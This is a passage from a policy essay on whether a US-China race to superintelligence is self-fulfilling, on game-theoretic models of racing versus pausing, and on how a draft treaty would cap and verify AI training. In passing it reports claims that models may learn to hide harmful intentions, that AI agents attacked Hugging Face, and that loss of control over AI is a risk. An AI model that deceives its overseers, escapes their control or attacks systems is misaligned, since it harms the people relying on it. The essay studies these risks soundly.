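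A blockade of Taiwan would hurt China badly. China depends on trade by sea, its companies still use American chips made in Taiwan, and a war could push Washington into the government AI project that Aschenbrenner expects. But China is becoming less dependent on those chips as Huawei and SMIC make more on the mainland. The United States is also reducing its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, which gives China somewhat less to gain from a blockade, but the American factories cannot yet replace those in Taiwan.

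## Whether the race framing creates the race

Sabotage and preventive war are dangers of a race in which both sides expect the winner to dominate the loser. Some of Aschenbrenner's critics argue that so far mainly Americans see AI as such a race, and that the United States could push China into racing by acting as if China were already racing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, Transformer reports. He and Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric as early as 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites them and argues that an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

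The charge has five steps:

1. American companies, officials and writers say that the United States must beat China to superintelligence.
2. The US government adopts policies meant to win.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States intends to dominate them.
4. China puts its money, chips and researchers behind an effort to get there first.
5. Americans take this effort as proof that they were right, and speed up.

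Critics who say the race framing creates the race have to show that each step causes the next. That means showing that the framing led Washington to adopt policies it would not have adopted anyway, and that Chinese leaders are reacting to American intentions and not simply to better AI. Critics also need evidence of a Chinese effort aimed at superintelligence, since China would want a large AI industry in any case. Finally, they need examples of Americans who cite China's response as confirmation and overlook their own part in it. There is plenty of evidence about American talk and policy, but much less about how China has reacted.

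### American talk and American policy

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's series came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

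Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, criticised the commission's evidence that China was racing. He looked at the 2017 plan from China's State Council, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's dollars. That falls between a market forecast's 2030 figures of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. Lovely considers the target a normal industrial ambition. But it predates large language models, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted by 2024.

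The commission's proposal had support. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. But Congress has not funded a crash programme for AGI. The commission's influence is easier to see in the career of Jacob Helberg, a member in 2024 who now leads Pax Silica for the State Department.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and opened by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulations, discouraging states from passing their own, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes this as a move towards state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

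But the administration was mostly running a different race from Aschenbrenner's. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Transformer reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration was also letting Nvidia resume some chip sales to China, to the dismay of security experts in Washington. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the others would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware.

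The idea of a race to superintelligence had more influence on policy under President Biden, whose 2022 chip controls came partly from officials worried about AGI. The Trump administration has used the word "race" mainly to justify deregulation and exports. The difference may not reassure Chinese leaders, since a plan for global dominance sounds threatening whichever technology it involves.

### What companies gained from the race

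*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the technology industry's part in this. One of the co-authors drew on it for the Transformer article.

The article gives many examples of companies citing competition with China to get what they wanted. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every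 proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. This is the earliest claim about a Chinese race to AGI in this account, and the least credible. One official later concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch.

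These examples show that talk about China is useful to companies, but not that it changed what the government did. Companies opposed regulation and wanted defence contracts long before the debate about superintelligence. They have also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls to hold China back, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, invoking the race makes many policies easier to pass but doesn't determine which ones pass.

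The race framing may have had a more consistent effect on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians have sacrificed domestic rules to the arms race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When members of both parties accept the same reason for speed, it is much harder to argue for a safety rule that would slow development.

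### How it looks from China

The third step, Chinese perception, has the least direct evidence. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a large AI conference in July 2025 when Washington released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics fear this effect because it weakens the people in Beijing most likely to oppose a race, but the evidence here is one person's remark, reported second-hand.

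The commission's own dealings with China are another sign. Michael Kuiken, its vice-chair, led a delegation there in July 2026, the first in seven years, and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) quotes Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. Chinese officials therefore see little to gain from letting technology executives speak to it frankly. With fewer meetings, the commission relies more on guesswork about China's aims and is more likely to misjudge them.

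China has reacted more clearly to American actions than to American speeches. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to harsher controls. Rhodium expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. This supports the view that American policy makes China more hostile, but a fight over chips and trade is very different from a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence.

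China didn't need Americans to tell it that AI was a competition. The 2017 Chinese plan that first alarmed Americans called AI "a new focus of international competition" and promised to seize the strategic initiative, as *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports. Any account that begins with American rhetoric and treats China as merely reacting leaves out this early plan.

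### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which attributes the story of such a race "almost entirely" to people associated with the United States. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They still think China might feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

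Their conclusion is reasonable, but they give little evidence of their own about China, devoting only a couple of sentences to its behaviour and relying on other people's articles for the details. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Rendall's co-authors Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued that no race to AGI was under way.

The Chinese government's publications and spending are better evidence. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, with adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine,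 electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as general-purpose AI.

Chinese policy on computing power also doesn't look like a sprint. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's scarce AI chips in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. Officials have instead steered companies away from Nvidia's chips to help domestic manufacturers. This would be a strange choice if the government expected the next two or three years to be decisive, but it makes sense if the goal is self-sufficiency in ten years.

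Several analyses suggest that China's AI priorities differ from those of U.S. companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they have fewer chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls the United States "obsessed" with AGI. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

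Even the American officials most worried about China often describe a race other than the one to superintelligence. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused Beijing of a state-backed strategy to make other countries depend on its open-weight models, and compared this to the spread of Huawei's cheap equipment through American phone networks. The commission's August report, as Guancha describes it, warned that China was using its factories and robots to collect data that American companies could not get from the internet. A country following either strategy could become very powerful without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

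### The evidence on the other side

Chinese companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's destination, and the heads of Zhipu AI and Alibaba have declared similar ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is a large sum by Chinese standards, though American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

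The state has shown some interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development and risks of general AI. Beijing also has a state-backed Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun, who doubts that larger language models will reach AGI and thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used research of this kind to argue in January 2025 that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including some modelled on the brain, while American companies have bet heavily on language models. If they are right, outsiders who look only for giant data centres could miss a Chinese effort. But a varied research programme does not amount to a race, and the Chinese models closest to the American frontier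 are still language models.

Public plans also can't show what leaders say in private. A government that had secretly decided to race would not announce it in a strategy for using AI in factories and hospitals. It could hide the decision for months or even a few years, but the power stations, chip purchases and missing researchers would be harder to hide.

Another problem with using the AI+ Initiative to show that China isn't racing is that the American Action Plan was also mostly about adoption, infrastructure and exports. By the same test, the US government wasn't racing to superintelligence in 2025 either, although American companies were. The fairest description is that companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, the American ones have far more money and chips, and neither government has organised its country around building it first.

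Aschenbrenner's argument can survive this evidence, because he wrote that China could compete once its government woke up, not that the government already had. The evidence is much more damaging to the commission, which asked for a crash programme based on a race it had not shown to exist.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and in August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

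In September 1961, US intelligence agencies used photographs from new spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number at about four. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy had already sped up its missile programmes, and they continued after the estimate was corrected. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in a speech that year that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

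The Soviet Union responded. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly because he had so few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. After he had to remove the missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles quickly, and by 1970 it had more of them in silos than the United States did.

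This history supports the middle of the critics' causal chain. A false estimate led to a real American build-up, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more. But the Soviet missile programme began before any American spoke of a gap, so the mistake probably made the race larger and faster rather than starting it. Khrushchev was also responding much more to American missiles and his own exposed weakness than to Kennedy's speeches. He had helped create the false impression by boasting, whereas Chinese leaders have not boasted of being close to superintelligence.

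The AI estimate may be harder to correct than the missile estimate, which could be checked by counting launchers in satellite images. An analyst can measure the electricity supply of a Chinese data centre and still not know whether its owner plans to build superintelligence or sell chatbots.

### What might wake Beijing anyway

Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to take superintelligence seriously once they can see from AI's capabilities that it is coming, whatever Americans say about it. If he is right, more tactful language in Washington would achieve very little.

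AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, is a good precedent. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, and China's State Council published its AI plan two months later. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The models of 2026, which can break into real companies' computers, are much more alarming than AlphaGo.

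This reply clears American rhetoric of much of the blame, but racing itself could still provoke China. If visible capability is what prompts Beijing to compete, an American crash programme would produce that capability sooner and give China less time to consider anything except catching up. Aschenbrenner accepts that China will join the race, and relies on the United States having a long enough lead by then.

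His second defence is that China might not match American restraint. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. The missile race also offers some support for this. The United States stopped adding missile silos in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept going and had about 1,600 by the mid-1970s. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". He left out that the United States had not really stopped building, since it was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each during those years.

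How much this matters depends on two chances: that China races if the United States does (a), and that China races even if the United States holds back (b). Those who call the race framing self-fulfilling are claiming that a is much larger than b. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm to the United States is 0 if neither country races, 20 if only the United States races, 60 if both race, and 100 if only China races. The expected harm is then 20 + 40a if the United States races and 100b if it holds back, so holding back is better when b is below 0.2 + 0.4a.

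| Chance that China races if the US does | Restraint is better if the chance that China races anyway is below | American racing must therefore raise the chance by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 34 points |
| 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Critics have to show that American behaviour has a large effect on China's choice if China is very likely to race once the United States does, but a much smaller effect is enough if China is hesitant anyway. The effect they need to show also depends on the earlier premises. If nuclear deterrence would survive and the harm from losing were only 70 instead of 100, the limit in the first row would rise from 56 to 80 per cent, and critics would need to show an effect of just over 10 points.

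The calculation treats restraint as a one-time choice, but the United States could hold back now and speed up later if China started a crash programme. This option makes restraint safer if Americans would notice the programme in time. It helps least if the intelligence explosion is very fast, as Aschenbrenner expects, because even a short delay in noticing could be a serious setback.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

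Both sides expect a Chinese crash programme in some circumstances, so the existence of one would not by itself show who was right. Its timing and the reasons Chinese officials gave for it would be more useful evidence.

| Observation | If American framing drives China | If AI capability drives China |
|---|---|---|
| When China mobilises | Soon after a major American policy or project | Soon after a striking new model, even if Washington has said little |
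| What Chinese officials cite in private | American plans for dominance and chip controls | Test results, hacking and military uses |
| What happens if Washington softens its language while AI keeps improving | China's effort slows | China's effort continues |
| What happens if American companies slow down but the hostile talk continues | China's effort continues | China has less reason to hurry |

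So far the timing gives little support to the view that American rhetoric quickly changes Chinese policy. After the commission called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024 and the White House announced a race for dominance in July 2025, Beijing's next major plan was about spreading AI through the economy, and it had been preparing that plan since at least early 2024. Three days after the Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. A slower effect is still possible, and Chinese leaders could have decided to race without changing their public plans.

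Mobilisation would probably leave visible signs. The Chinese government might concentrate chips in one project, buy every foreign chip it could get, stop researchers from publishing, or put the leading labs under military control. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which is a small step in this direction. But Chinese labs still publish much of their work.

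A sudden end to open-weight releases would be a more ambiguous sign of a race. A lab that expected its next model to decide the balance of power would be foolish to give it away, so continued publication is evidence against a race. But the House Homeland Security Committee says China has begun to make money from the dependence its free models created. A company might keep its best model private simply to charge for it.

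Events in 2026 have made the two accounts harder to tell apart. American models improved enough to alarm their own developers, and in the same months Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. If China starts a crash programme in 2027, its leaders will have had both the models' progress and Trump's statement as reasons.

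## Whether an agreement could hold before anyone wins

By late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had begun a crash programme to build superintelligence, so the two governments could still agree not to start one. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse, which is why he would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. If he is wrong, the United States could prevent a Chinese victory without winning the race.

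### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". A government would have no reason to sign one unless it believed in superintelligence. But a government that believed in it enough to be afraid would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and would be strongly tempted to break the treaty. Each side would expect the other to feel that temptation, so even a government that wanted to keep the treaty might race to avoid coming second. He adds that climate treaties have a poor record, although climate change seems to him a far easier problem.

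He makes this claim about a close race and the early period around the arrival of superintelligence, but he expects rules to hold later, once a coalition with a large lead can enforce them.

Situational Awareness explains in a note why some arms treaties last. American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s cut the number of nuclear weapons but left each side with thousands. A crash programme to build more would not have stopped the other side from retaliating, so neither had much to gain by cheating. Disarmament to zero, or close to it, would be unstable because a few hidden weapons could give one side a decisive advantage.

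The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty during the 1980s and signed it in 1991. It allowed each of them 6,000 warheads. If one had secretly built 300 more, it would have had 5 per cent more than its rival and would still have faced destruction in a war. If both had disarmed completely, the same 300 warheads would have given the country that cheated a nuclear monopoly.

Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would be like disarming to zero while technology was changing quickly. If a few months decided the outcome, one secret project could overtake everyone who obeyed the rules. He also says the naval treaties that followed the First World War made matters less stable, and cites research on them.

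Naval arms control worked better than he suggests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships and stopped most battleship construction. It lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had decided to leave, but it had held back the naval arms race for 14 years, partly because battleships took years to build and could not be hidden.

The temptation to cheat depends largely on breakout time, the time a cheat would need to gain a decisive lead. For AI, that depends on how close the technology is to AGI when governments halt development. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If AGI still required a thousandfold increase at the time of the halt, a country that resumed at the old pace would need about three years to reach it. If it required only a tenfold increase, the country would need about one year. A secret project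 would probably take longer, since it could not openly buy chips or hire researchers. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger against a treaty signed just before AGI than against an early one, but more than two years have passed since he made it.

### Tegmark's suicide race and tool AI

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) answers Amodei's entente strategy by denying that there is a prize worth cheating for. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that in a "suicide race" both lose if either finishes, because nobody will be able to control the winner's AI.

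Tegmark's argument depends on his claim that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He said most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which may only teach them to hide what they would do. He expected developers to build AGI by combining language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling these hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company that might lose the race should want to share its plan so that the winner could control its AI.

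Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding new medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk and show that it was very small. Tegmark notes that regulators hold jet engines to a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent an hour and nuclear reactors to a meltdown risk below 0.0001 per cent a year. He thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

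Tegmark expects China and the United States to adopt AI standards for the same reason countries test drugs, which is to protect their own people whether or not their rivals do the same. The two countries would later make their standards compatible, and then press other countries to follow. This plan is attractive because it doesn't begin with a treaty.

But approving an unsafe drug does not give a country power over its rivals. A government that thought it had a good chance of controlling AGI might enforce the standards on private companies and exempt its own project. The line between tools and AGI has also become harder to draw since 2024. Companies sold the AI agents of 2026 as tools for writing software and other work, but agents of this kind attacked Hugging Face.

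One reader replied to Tegmark that refusing to race is different from agreeing not to race, and that governments are bad at making such agreements. Another thought the main disagreement was over whether people should fear losing control of AI more than permanent dictatorship. This reader guessed that Amodei thinks dictatorship is more likely if nobody acts to prevent it. If that guess is right, it would explain how two people who both fear uncontrolled AI can disagree about racing.

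### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory offers a way to state this disagreement more exactly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

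| Payoff to one country | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs here are in the order that fits the paper's explanation, because its table seems to list them in the reverse of the usual order. Read in the usual order, the table would make restraint the better choice even against a country that was racing, which contradicts the paper's text.

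Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. If the United States also holds back, its expected payoff is 10p. If it races, its expected payoff is 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9. On these payoffs, the United States should hold back even if it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that China will race.

An agreement would then need only a little trust to hold, which would be a strong answer to Aschenbrenner. But this result depends on assigning racing alone a payoff of 2, which makes an unopposed victory worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a low payoff, including the risks of war, loss of control and the collapse of American democracy. Aschenbrenner would choose a much higher payoff.

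Let W be the value of winning with the AI under control, and q the chance of losing control of it, an outcome worth 0. Racing while the other country holds back is then worth (1 − q)W. If that is more than 10, the value of mutual restraint, each country does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. For W = 20, this happens when q is below 50 per cent. If q is higher, restraint pays when p, the chance that the other country holds back, is greater than 1/(11 − (1 − q)W). The table gives the trust each side would need.

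| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if W = 12 | Trust needed if W = 20 | Trust needed if W = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 26% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 16% | 33% | No amount is enough |
| 80% | 12% | 14% | 33% |

If the value of winning, W, is 20, Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 2 implies a 90 per cent chance of losing control. They say they take no position on how likely that is, but their example works only if losing control is likely or winning is worth little. Their dispute with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about W and the chance of losing control, q. Winning is worth less if nuclear deterrence survives, because the winner cannot dictate terms. It is worth even less if a small group also uses the AI to take over the winning country.

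The low threshold also depends on a mutual race being worth only 1 to each side. Suppose that W is 20, q is 60 per cent, each side has an even chance of winning a race, and the loser gets nothing. The race is then worth 4 to each side, and the trust needed for restraint doubles from 33 to 67 per cent. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a race could also start a war, which would lower that value.

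They give their own example, in which a government chooses to race. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, even if cheating remained possible.

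A promise alone would do little to lower that chance. Leaders who break one lose credibility, but Katzke and Futerman point out that no such penalty can outweigh a state's survival. They rely on verification instead. Inspections let each country see that the other is holding back, and respond if it stops doing so, although they do not change what either would gain by winning.

### When a pause would be in a country's interest

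Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model in which the result can be a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or neither. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

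Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount C, so if C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

If two equally capable states get nothing from losing and are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory when both pause. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but that includes a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its chance of a safe victory is therefore 69.5 per cent, a gain of 19.5 points. Racing is worth it only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe victory, is less than 19.5/12.3, or about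 1.6.

If the other state is already racing, pausing does much less good. It reduces the total chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, and it cuts the pausing state's own chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 per cent. C would have to be about 8.9 for a state to pause then. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states, with one change at a time.

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Depends on trust if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
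|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| A safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the three outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. If one state is ahead, a fourth is possible, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. With a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, the leader pauses whenever C is above about 1.4, but its rival keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, if the United States led, its pause would give China a chance to overtake it, as Aschenbrenner fears.

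The last row of the table shows a way to make a pause more likely without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Each side has less reason to race if losing would be less terrible. A credible promise to respect the loser's independence would make losing less terrible, if both countries made it before either was clearly winning.

The model's main weakness is that a state can still win while it pauses, so a pause in effect means developing AI slowly and with perfect safety. In the example with a clear leader, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first even if both states pause. Under a real moratorium it could not win, so the model overstates how likely the United States is to agree to one. The model also leaves out inspectors and treats the decision to pause as a single choice, although either state could resume development at any time.

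The 15 per cent risk is another important assumption. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead, C would have to reach about 2.9 before two equal states could both prefer a pause. A government that took extinction seriously might still easily meet that threshold, since extinction would be far worse than foreign domination.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Their evidence is mostly about researchers, the American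 public and governments that have since left power. They offer little evidence of what Xi and Trump believe, which matters most in their model.

### What an agreement would have to control

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, each would have to let the other check that it was complying. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure, but a country that shows them too much gives away military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this tradeoff is the main reason arms control is rare.

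Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to prevent any general treaty on military AI, because military and civilian systems look alike and are in use everywhere. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, since it would need the very largest data centres. But companies train their best models for ordinary customers, often in the data centres that serve those customers. Until late in the process, a superintelligence project might look much like work on the next commercial model.

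The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), would restrict all large training runs, whatever their purpose. The proposed halt could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country.

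The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement bans it |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | The agreement bans it |
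| Keeping AI chips together | The equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | The owner must house them in a declared, monitored site |

The ban would apply to models smaller than some that companies had already released, such as DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful.

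The rule on chips would apply only to groups larger than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would affect very few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find all such groups and put them in declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, which is practical because so few companies make them.

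Inspectors inside the data centres would have to distinguish between running a model and training one. They could measure electricity use and network traffic, install cameras, or repeat some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Chips that reliably reported their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions are two to five years away.

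The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but consider it unavoidable. Algorithms have improved so quickly that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. Without the research ban, the limits on training would soon be largely ineffective. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and protect whistleblowers.

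### How a country could cheat

Hidden chips are the obvious danger to an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends this estimate to larger clusters and to a training run 100 times as large, assuming every chip works equally efficiently.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard they would be to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
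|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Likely to be fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A country could therefore break the rule secretly without getting close to superintelligence. To complete the larger run in months, it would need roughly 10,000 hidden chips, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding those from their electricity use and construction work. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect inspections can still be useful.

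The cheat would do much better if it also kept improving its algorithms. After two years of secret research at the recent pace, 1,000 chips would match the larger run in about four months instead of three years. A sudden discovery could help even more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

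Secret research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. Intelligence agencies could follow that many people, but a government would need to hide only a few dozen of them to make progress. The draft relies heavily on a member of such a group informing on it.

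The draft's rules for surprise inspections are weak. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so a country that was cheating could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, any member can demand one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. China and the United States would still have their own spies and satellites, and each would presumably take a veto as a sign of guilt, but they would lack the evidence an inspection could provide.

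Delay has also made an agreement harder to monitor. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could let countries run them freely. By September 2026, according to Amodei, AI was helping to build its own successors. An agreement signed now would have to stop the training of new models and also let inspectors monitor what existing ones are working on. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring would be more intrusive and might become impossible as models improved.

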